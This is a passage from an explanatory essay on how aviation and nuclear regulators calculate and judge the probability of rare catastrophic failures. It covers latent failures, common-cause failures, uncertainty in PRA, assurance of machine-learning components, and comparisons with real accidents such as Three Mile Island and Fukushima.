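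Manufacturers do not always calculate a probability, even for a catastrophic condition. If an installation is simple and closely resembles one with a good service record, engineers may be able to use that record and the independence of the installation's backups to argue that it meets the requirement. For new or complex systems, they usually need a fault tree, as in a reactor PRA.

### Two channels and a hidden failure

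The fault tree gives the probability that the failure condition occurs on an average flight. Dividing this by the length of that flight in hours gives the *average probability per flight hour*. This figure is meant to predict the number of times the condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly.

Suppose a system has two channels, A and B, either of which can do the job alone, and losing both is catastrophic. Each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), the failures are independent, and the crew confirms that both channels work before every flight. On a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

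On a ten-hour flight, each channel of the same equipment has ten times as long to fail, so the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is exactly the limit.

Now suppose the flights last one hour again, but channel B can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it only once every 1,000 flight hours. Engineers call this a *latent failure*. Just after a test, B is almost certainly working. Just before the next one, there is about a 1% chance that it has failed (1,000 × 10⁻⁵). On average the chance is about 0.5%, and if B has already failed, losing A is enough to cause a catastrophe. The average probability of a catastrophe is therefore about 0.005 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 50, although the parts are as reliable as before.

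The risk only needs to be averaged over the 1,000 hours between two tests, because the pattern then repeats. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* likewise defines it as an average over the aircraft's life or over the cycle of repair intervals. The risk on the last flight before a test is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the average.

Testing B every 20 hours would bring the average down to about 10⁻⁹. In its examples, the FAA uses a more cautious shortcut that takes the chance of a hidden failure at the end of the interval rather than the middle, which would shorten the interval to 10 hours. A monitor that warned the crew as soon as B failed would be better, and the FAA expects manufacturers to add one if it is practical. The monitor can also fail, so the fault tree includes it as a separate item.

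Since 2024, if a hidden failure would leave a design one further failure from catastrophe, the design has had to meet two additional limits. The probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the remaining failures that could cause the catastrophe must have a combined probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. Channel A just meets the second limit. Channel B has a 1% chance of having failed by the end of the interval, which is ten times the first limit. Testing it every 100 hours would fix that, but the average probability of catastrophe would still be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

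These limits can reject a design whose average risk is acceptable. In one of the FAA's examples, a part that fails once in 10 million hours has a backup with up to a 0.4% chance of having failed unnoticed. The chance of losing both on a 2.5-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the average limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The design still fails because too many aircraft would be flying with a failed backup, where losing the first part would be catastrophic.

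Averaging could also hide a danger that exists only briefly. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on each flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is under the limit. The FAA instead has the manufacturer divide by one hour, however long the flight is, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and puts the failure over the limit.

### What the calculation leaves out

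No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. This rule is older than the numerical targets, and it means a manufacturer can't satisfy the regulation by showing that one vital part fails less than once in a billion hours. It is much easier to check the failure rates of two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours. In its first million flight hours, a fleet with the two-channel system should have about 20 channel failures, enough to reveal a badly wrong estimate.

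The FAA also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. A shared power supply that could disable both channels would therefore break the rule even if the calculated probability were below 10⁻⁹. Engineers look for such links by examining equipment installed close together, considering outside events such as a burst tyre or a lightning strike, and checking for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect both channels.

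The probability requirements have exceptions. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen, but they may not use a probability to argue this. Other regulations cover some dangers that designers cannot entirely prevent, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing. The FAA also exempts emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

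The calculation includes no failure rate for software. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot measure a low enough rate, and the FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system. It relies on *development assurance*, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels, from E for software that cannot affect safety to A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. At level A, testers must show that each condition in the code can by itself change the outcome of the decision it belongs to.

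The level describes how carefully people developed the program, not how often it will fail. If both channels in the example run the same program, one mistake in it could disable both at once. The 10⁻¹⁰ figure would still be correct for random hardware failures, but it would not account for that mistake.

The calculation also leaves out human error. Reactor analysts estimate how often operators will make a mistake, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by flight crews or mechanics. Specialists, sometimes using simulator or flight tests, judge whether the crew would recognise a problem and have time to deal with it. If so, the analysis can treat the crew's response as successful; otherwise, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

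Suppose that a fault occurs once in a million hours and is harmless if the crew responds correctly. If crews got it wrong one time in 100, the fault would cause a catastrophe at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit, but the calculated result would not change because it assumes a correct response. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of pilots' response times in the new circular.

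Even for the hardware, the failure rates describe parts in the middle of their lives, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. Manufacturers must set replacement times for parts whose ageing could be dangerous. The analysis excludes sabotage and assumes that the factory builds the aircraft to the approved design and that airlines operate and maintain it by the approved procedures.

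### What a result below 10⁻⁹ shows

The FAA says that the numbers in its guidance "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They apply to hazards that it calls "statistically controllable", mostly combinations of equipment failures whose individual rates engineers can estimate. By the original British estimate, hazards in system design caused only a tenth of severe accidents, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented the other nine-tenths.

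A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour supports only the conclusion that combinations of equipment failures should almost never produce this particular failure condition, provided the parts fail independently and at the assumed rates, and people carry out the checks and procedures as expected. The FAA regards such a result as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It generally wants qualitative arguments as well, because the analysis is uncertain.

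A manufacturer cannot rely on a calculation that meets the 10⁻⁹ limit if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. A condition that really meets the limit will probably never occur in a fleet's lifetime, so even one occurrence is a reason to doubt the model behind the calculation.

The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it believes service experience has shown that they achieve acceptable safety when combined with fail-safe design and qualitative guidance. But that record reflects all these measures together, so it can't show how much the 10⁻⁹ figure contributed or whether 10⁻⁸ would have done as well.

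The result also looks more precise than the input data justify. The FAA acknowledges in paragraph 7.6.4 of the circular that component failure rates are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates of the probability of a failure condition. Manufacturers must allow for this in a way that errs on the side of safety. Under paragraph 7.9, they must also identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods. They can use experience with similar equipment if they allow for differences in its design, use and environment.

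If they cannot validate an assumption on which the result depends, they can make the analysis or the design more conservative, for example by testing channel B more often than the calculation requires. They can also collect data once the system is in service and perhaps lengthen the interval between tests.

The other option is to show that the uncertainty would not change the conclusion. If both channels in the original two-channel design failed three times as often as expected, the result would be nine times higher, because the calculation multiplies the two rates together. At 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, it would still pass. If they failed five times as often, the result would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which passes only if the FAA applies its tolerance of a factor of three. Adding backups lowers the calculated probability but makes it more sensitive to an error that affects all the rates. With three channels, a fivefold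 error raises the result by a factor of 125.

The data for outside conditions can be even less certain. The FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight for a fire in a cargo compartment. For a situation in which the aircraft needs its stall warning, it lists both 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Multiplying the warning system's failure rate by the second figure instead of the first would give a result 2,500 times lower.

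### Components that learn from data

Machine learning causes difficulties mainly for development assurance. In conventional aircraft software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, and its internal numbers do not correspond to such requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, explains that conventional techniques assume a designer who can account for every aspect of the design, and acknowledges that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI.

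Machine learning has nevertheless contributed to aircraft safety equipment. Older collision-avoidance systems followed rules engineers wrote for particular scenarios. The standards for the newer ACAS X replaced those rules with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI like this, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It wants separate assurance methods for the two and plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses first. It also insists on treating AI as a tool for which the designer is responsible, and avoids describing it in human terms.

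The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is a draft standard from a joint American and European industry committee, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models trained on labelled examples and then left unchanged. It goes no higher than development assurance level C, normally the level for software whose failure would have a major effect. The manufacturer must still do a functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for a higher level.

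The committee has therefore put off the question of how to show that a machine-learning component is safe enough for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Less critical functions need fewer hours of evidence. A major failure condition is allowed up to about once in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours without a failure would support a claim that a component meets this limit. Simulation could provide that many hours if the simulated conditions represent real flights.

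The draft also treats errors differently from the standards for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE judge the safety of a machine-learning component by whether it reaches set performance thresholds, with an accepted level of error. For example, a model might have to recognise a runway in 99.9% of images, and the rest of the system would have to handle the other 0.1%. Once a model meets its requirements, the committee regards it as correct software like any other.

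The first American ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31. It also listed a June 2027 target for a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

Another approach is to limit what a machine-learning component can do. In *run-time assurance*, a simpler monitor watches the component and switches to a trusted backup if its behaviour becomes unsafe. In principle, this allows the two-channel calculation to be used again. If the component behaved unsafely once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup failed in one of every million such cases, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁹ per hour. That figure would be valid only if the situations that made the component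 behave unsafely did not also make the monitor fail. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, examines run-time assurance among other methods. It concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends new standards specific to AI.

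The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards binding rules. On November 10, 2025, it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to apply the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they also allow for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), they apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The consultation closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments or its second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

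In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) said developers should define the conditions in which a system will operate, and provide evidence that it performs safely within them and that the training data represent them. They should also watch for declining performance once the system is in use. EASA links this evidence to the existing safety assessment and says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

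In June 2026, EASA released a draft of further technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The manufacturer of an aircraft with no pilot on board would have to rely on equipment or someone on the ground to correct a failure.

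## How wrong a calculated probability can be

Analysts who calculate the probability of a rare accident may use the wrong input numbers, describe the system wrongly, or leave something out. The NRC calls the resulting doubts parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. In its guidance, NUREG-1855, the agency explains how reactor operators should deal with each before they use a PRA to support a request to the agency.

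### Uncertain inputs

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about input numbers, such as how often a pump fails to start. Failures are often rare, and maintenance records don't always show whether a fault would have stopped the pump from working in an accident. Parameter uncertainty is the easiest kind to quantify, because analysts already draw each input from a range of values when they calculate the mean.

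The NRC warns that the computer should draw one failure rate for two similar valves and use it for both, because analysts usually estimate the two rates from the same data. If the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for both. In the NRC's example, a system fails if two valves both fail to open, and the average failure probability of each is 0.0015. Multiplying the averages gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, but drawing one value for both gives an average of 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2.7 times as high. The difference comes from the analysts' uncertainty about the valves' true failure rate, since the valves in this example don't cause each other to fail or share a cause of failure.

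### Mean or 95th percentile

The draws produce a range of results, and whether a plant meets its goal can depend on which point in the range the regulator uses. Suppose a plant's results follow a lognormal curve, with half of them below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and one in twenty above 3 × 10⁻⁴:

| Statistic | Core damage per reactor-year | Compared with the 10⁻⁴ benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Median (half the results are lower) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Passes easily |
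| Mean | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Passes narrowly |
| 95th percentile (95% of the results are lower) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Fails by a factor of three |

The plant passes because the NRC uses the mean, even though the plant's own analysts would see about a one in five chance that the true frequency is above the benchmark. The NRC notes that the mean in a typical PRA is around the 70th to 80th percentile. So if a plant's mean is exactly at the goal, its analysts think there is a 20–30% chance that it misses the goal.

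The mean is the right number for predicting how many accidents will happen across many reactors. But someone who wants to know whether a particular plant has met the goal needs a percentile, and must decide how confident to be. At 95% confidence, the plant in the table would pass only if all its results fell by two-thirds.

The highest results, which are often the least certain, can also decide whether a plant passes. If the analysts kept the same median but decided that one result in twenty was above 9 × 10⁻⁴, the mean would rise to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the plant would fail. In a 1996 letter attached to Callan's *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998), the ACRS supported using means in general but cautioned that they may not be appropriate for very broad distributions. It advised investigating why the uncertainty was so large.

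### Failures with a shared cause

Model uncertainty is doubt about a model's structure and assumptions. It arises when experts could reasonably represent part of a system in several ways and disagree on which is best. For example, they may disagree about how to treat common-cause failures, and that choice can change the result far more than an error in an input number.

The aircraft system with two channels, each failing at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, had a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of losing both on a one-hour flight if the failures were independent. If 1% of each channel's failures instead have a cause that also disables the other, the system loses both channels at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is 1,000 times the first result and 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. A third channel would not help if the same causes disabled it too.

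The system stays within the limit of 10⁻⁹ only if shared causes account for no more than one in 10,000 of each channel's failures. By the 3/n rule, confirming this from service records would take 30,000 failures of channel A, none of which also disabled channel B. Channel A would need 3 billion flight hours to fail that many times. Checking the limit by counting catastrophes would take just as long, because losing both channels is the catastrophe.

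Engineers still have to estimate the effect of any shared causes they haven't found. Reactor analysts have several methods for this. The simplest, the beta-factor model, uses a single fraction like the 1% above.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first major PRA of American reactors, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), had this problem. Its analysts examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. When the NRC published the study, it announced that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying from a reactor accident. After a congressman raised concerns, the agency asked a group led by Harold Lewis of the University of California to review the work.

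Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its ranges of uncertainty were too narrow. The study's analysts had too little data for many inputs, could not properly quantify common-cause failures, and made statistical errors. They also did not allow for differences between the two reactors they studied and the other 98. Some assumptions were pessimistic, such as giving no credit for a crew's ability to improvise, but the reviewers could not tell how far these offset the optimistic ones.

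One of the calculations Lewis and colleagues criticised was for the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. As a lower bound, the study's analysts assumed that rods fail independently, which gave (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². As an upper bound, they assumed that in 1% of cases where one rod fails, all three do, which gave 10⁻⁶. They took the geometric mean of the two bounds, 10⁻⁹, as their estimate. An ordinary average would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the analysts' procedure "boggles the mind", and thought it better to report only bounds when the data were this poor.

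Some nuclear industry analysts thought the study had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also found the study's error ranges too small by a factor of 13, and agreed with the reviewers that the study had claimed too much precision.

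In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. Its chairman sent Congress a statement that the agency no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). NRC staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

### Testing assumptions and asking experts

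NUREG-1855 deals with model uncertainty mostly by testing how much each doubtful assumption matters. The NRC asks analysts to list the assumptions on which experts could reasonably differ, pick out those relevant to the decision, and recalculate the result with credible alternatives. As a shortcut, they can set a doubtful failure probability to 1. If the result still meets the guideline, it would also do so with any other value for that probability.

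For the invented plant with a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the analysts put the chance of failing to restore power in time at 0.1. Changing this to 1 raises the total to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is still below the benchmark. They also assumed a 0.1 chance that operators could not control the plant from elsewhere after a fire in the cable room. Changing that to 1 raises the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the benchmark. This assumption could decide whether the plant passes, so the analysts must examine realistic alternatives to it. They must also test related assumptions together, because two changes that each keep the total below the benchmark may together push it above.

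Analysts can avoid this work by using a "consensus model", a published, peer-reviewed and widely used method that the NRC has accepted for the purpose. Sharing a method makes results easier to compare, but the method can still be wrong.

Analysts can also include several models and weight each by how credible they think it is. Suppose experts give a 70% chance to a model that puts core damage at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year and a 30% chance to one that puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted mean is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant passes. The NRC says this approach is not typical, but it was used in NUREG-1150, the agency's study of severe accidents at five plants. The study relied partly on expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting specialists' judgements as probabilities. The NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150 in 1989 to update the Reactor Safety Study, and commissioned a peer review because it considered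 the report's credibility critical.

Expert opinions can be accurate. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that betting odds at racetracks agree remarkably well with the results over time. They considered expert opinions necessary in a PRA, but worried about cases in which nobody had any relevant experience, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. Unlike bettors, who learn the result within minutes, a specialist who estimates the chance of a one-in-a-million accident may never find out whether the estimate was right. Combining several opinions doesn't correct an error if the specialists all rely on the same mistaken theory.

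Another way to reveal model uncertainty is a benchmark exercise, in which separate teams analyse the same system and compare their answers. Nuclear organisations have done this for digital control systems and for leaks during reactor shutdowns. The leak results depend heavily on estimates of human error, which can differ even between analysts who use the same method. In the cable-room example, a team that put the chance of operator failure at 0.5 instead of 0.1 would calculate a total of 7 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the original result.

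### What the model leaves out

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about causes of accidents that are missing from the model. Leaving an accident sequence out of a PRA always lowers the calculated total. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the model may offset this, but only by luck.

Analysts know about some of a PRA's omissions, which may include earthquakes or accidents while the reactor is shut down. If the missing part could affect a decision, the NRC asks the operator to add it, change the request so that the missing part no longer matters, or show that its contribution is small even under pessimistic assumptions. Analysts can ignore an initiating event if its average frequency is below 10⁻⁸ per year. They can also drop minor accident sequences, but everything they drop must normally add up to less than 5% of the total for that type of hazard, so that they can't discard a serious sequence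 by splitting it into many small ones.

PRAs typically leave out some known causes of accidents, such as ageing equipment and poor company organisation, because analysts do not agree on how to model them.

Analysts cannot calculate the contribution of causes they have not thought of. Lewis and colleagues considered a complete list of causes impossible in principle, and said analysts should aim to show with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions. The Reactor Safety Study had not convinced them that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were negligible.

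Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that these assessments systematically underestimate risk because they leave out unknown causes of accidents. They write that known causes may account for only a small fraction of the total risk in new systems. If that fraction were a tenth, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁵ would mean a true probability of 10⁻⁴. They propose a statistical method for estimating the missing part.

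### The chance that the analysis is flawed

Analysts can also miscalculate or rely on a mistaken theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of such a flaw can matter more than the calculated number. Their main example was the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, but the argument applies to any rare accident.

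Let X be the accident and A the statement that the analysis is sound. The analysis gives only P(X|A), the probability of the accident if the analysis is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose an analysis gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the accident has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour if it is, then:

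P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

This is 11 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a collider safety analysis that took about 30 steps. Even if the chance of error at each step were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

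The probability of the accident if the analysis is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the conclusion depends heavily on it:

| Probability of the accident if the analysis is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ in their example, which makes the overall probability 1,000 times the calculated one. With 10⁻⁷ instead, the possibility of a flaw would hardly matter. A flawed analysis can also have a correct conclusion. Five years after one collider began operating, two researchers found a gap in the argument for its safety. After correcting it, they still concluded that the risk was tiny, at less than 10⁻¹² per year.

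Operating experience can limit this uncertain number. If aircraft of one type have flown 30 million hours without a particular failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour, however bad the analysis was. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the second term then adds only about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The argument is much stronger for a new system, which has no such record.

The possibility of a flawed analysis also matters more when the calculated probability is smaller. Suppose a reactor has a calculated core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but the true frequency could be one in 100 years if the analysis is flawed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw then adds 10⁻⁵, or a third of the original figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic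 risks. For a number that small, practically all the remaining risk is that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues point out that a probability of 10⁻⁹ can rise a great deal but fall very little, which is their answer to the objection that a flawed analysis could just as well have overestimated the risk. They recommend checking the model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents and having other people repeat the work independently. If two analyses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But analysts often learn the same methods and use the same data. If 1% of flaws affect both analyses, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000, just as shared causes made the two aircraft channels less reliable.

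### Ranking weaknesses and judging compliance

Defenders of PRA can accept that its totals are doubtful and still find it useful. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) describes it as a tool for assessing the strengths and weaknesses of a plant's design and operation. The Reactor Safety Study had already shown PRA's value for this by finding that small leaks, human errors and disturbances to normal operation contributed significantly to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not adjusted its priorities enough in response.

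Comparisons can be more reliable than totals because some errors cancel out. In the earlier example, more generator maintenance raised the frequency of the grid-loss sequence by 20%, from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the grid fails three times as often as the analysts assumed, both figures triple and the increase is still 20%. But the NRC's limits on changes to a plant apply to the absolute increase, which also triples, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

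Errors that affect only one side of a comparison do not cancel. The NRC warns that a pessimistic analysis of one hazard, such as fire, can distort the ranking of a plant's equipment. A new design may also look safer than an old one partly because people have had less time to discover how it fails.

The defenders' other answer is defence in depth, which means providing several layers of protection without relying too heavily on any one. At a nuclear plant, the layers include measures to prevent accidents, equipment to control them, the containment and evacuation plans. These can work even against an accident that nobody foresaw. The NRC relies on them, together with safety margins and monitoring, to deal with unknown omissions from a PRA. It said in 1995 that it did not intend PRA to replace defence in depth (Federal Register, 1995).

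Defence in depth is a good reason to accept a plant whose calculated risk is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the calculation is right. A containment can protect the public after the core melts, but it can't reduce the frequency of core damage. An earthquake could also damage several layers of defence at once.

These replies support using PRA to find weaknesses, compare similar designs and decide where to spend money on safety, but they give much less support to treating a calculated total as proof that a plant meets its goal. A calculated core damage frequency of 10⁻⁷ would still meet the 10⁻⁴ benchmark if it were 1,000 times too low, but one of 8 × 10⁻⁵ would fail if it were 30% too low. The NRC therefore asks for more justification the closer a result is to the guideline. A result above the goal is often more informative than one below it, because it identifies particular accident sequences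 that the operator can fix or study.

A large margin is less reassuring when the goal is 10⁻⁹, because the chance that the analysis is flawed does not fall with the calculated probability. In the example where the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability is 10⁻⁵ if it is, reducing the calculated probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would lower the overall probability only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸.

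## How modelled risks compared with what later happened

Operating experience can test parts of a model of a rare accident, though it can't replace the model. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to check the failure rates used in the calculation. Analysts can also compare the sequences in their models with incidents in which several safeguards failed but the remaining ones prevented an accident. Occasionally, so many accidents happen that the calculated total accident rate becomes hard to believe.

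### Failure rates of parts and systems

The inputs to nuclear probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) have proved fairly accurate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the NRC compared the operating records of selected reactor components with the failure rates in earlier PRAs and found general agreement. It also compared five types of safety system and found reasonably consistent results for four, with too little data to judge the fifth. When early analysts relied on expert judgement for the frequency of initiating events, their estimates were usually higher than later statistics indicated.

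Some of this agreement is expected, because analysts take component failure rates from operating records. The agreement is also weak evidence about how often several safeguards fail together, which is much rarer than a single component failing.

### Counting core damage accidents

By the end of 2013, the world's power reactors had operated for about 15,200 reactor-years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several researchers divided the number of serious accidents by the reactor-years up to that time. Siu and colleagues wrote partly in response to critics who pointed out that the results were much higher than the frequencies in PRAs. They compare estimates by Cochran, Kaiser, and Lelieveld and colleagues, and add one of their own for the United States:

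| Estimate | Accidents counted | Accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11, including several at early or experimental reactors | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran, 2011, only boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment | 3, all at Fukushima | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser, 2012 | 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
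| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4: Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Siu and colleagues, United States only | 1: Three Mile Island | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Most of the differences come from choices about what to count. Cochran's first estimate includes partial damage at small early reactors, while Lelieveld and colleagues count only accidents with the highest international severity rating, which excludes Three Mile Island. Kaiser treats Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused it, while the others count each damaged reactor separately.

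All these rates are above the American benchmark of 10⁻⁴. American PRAs give much lower figures. Siu and colleagues found recent PRA results for 61 reactors, which averaged about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year with fires and earthquakes included. If every reactor in the world had always had that frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents by the end of 2013 would have been 0.76, and the chance of at least six independent accidents would have been about 1 in 7,000. Counting Fukushima once leaves four accidents, and the chance of at least that many is about 1 in 130. Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike any American power reactor. Excluding both leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is about 18%.

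The historical record is therefore strong evidence that the average core damage frequency of the world's reactors has been above 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. It is much weaker evidence against the PRAs of present American plants. The United States had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, and at a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ the chance of at least one in that time is about 17%.

Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Calculated core damage frequencies for American boiling-water reactors range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, and operators made many changes after Three Mile Island and later accidents. This is a good reason not to use the world average for a particular plant. But the evidence that plants have become safer also comes largely from probabilistic risk assessments. The calculated frequency of core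 damage somewhere in the United States fell from about 1 in 100 per year in the mid-1990s to about 1 in 200 in the 2010s, which Siu and colleagues attribute partly to better plants and partly to changes in the models. Both frequencies are so low that a few decades without an accident would not confirm either one.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

The defences at Fukushima Daiichi were designed for a tsunami of up to about 5.7 metres. In 2008, engineers working for the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a type of earthquake a government panel considered possible could send water 15.7 metres high onto the site. TEPCO did not regard the scenario as established. It asked a civil engineering society to study the method and did not build higher defences in the meantime. The tsunami of March 11, 2011 reached about 15 metres.

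The 2008 calculation gave the height of a possible tsunami but not its frequency, and Japanese PRAs of the time concentrated on faults inside the plant and left tsunamis out. If analysts had expected such a wave once in 1,000 years and given it a 50% chance of causing core damage, tsunamis alone would have added 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year to the estimated core damage frequency, five times the American benchmark. That estimate would have been very uncertain, but TEPCO would have had to justify a lower figure or improve the plant.

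The tsunami also disabled equipment at several reactors at once. Unit 1 suffered core damage about 4 hours into the accident, Unit 3 after 42 hours and Unit 2 after 77 hours. A PRA that treats each reactor separately can miss both the shared cause and the difficulty of managing three accidents together.

Siu and colleagues reject the complaint that PRAs failed to predict Fukushima. They say that PRAs describe what could happen and how likely it is, much as a gambler knows that two dice are most likely to total seven without knowing the next roll. Analysts may also leave out a scenario they consider possible, because they judge it unimportant to the decision or don't know enough to include it. This answers critics who expected a forecast of the accident, but is less help to a regulator who has to compare an incomplete risk total with a safety goal.

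The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant exposed a gap in the *Reactor Safety Study*, which contained only a cursory analysis of the risk from such fires. Analysts later developed detailed fire models. But the study's finding about small leaks proved relevant in 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident began with a loss of feedwater and a relief valve that stuck open and let coolant escape.

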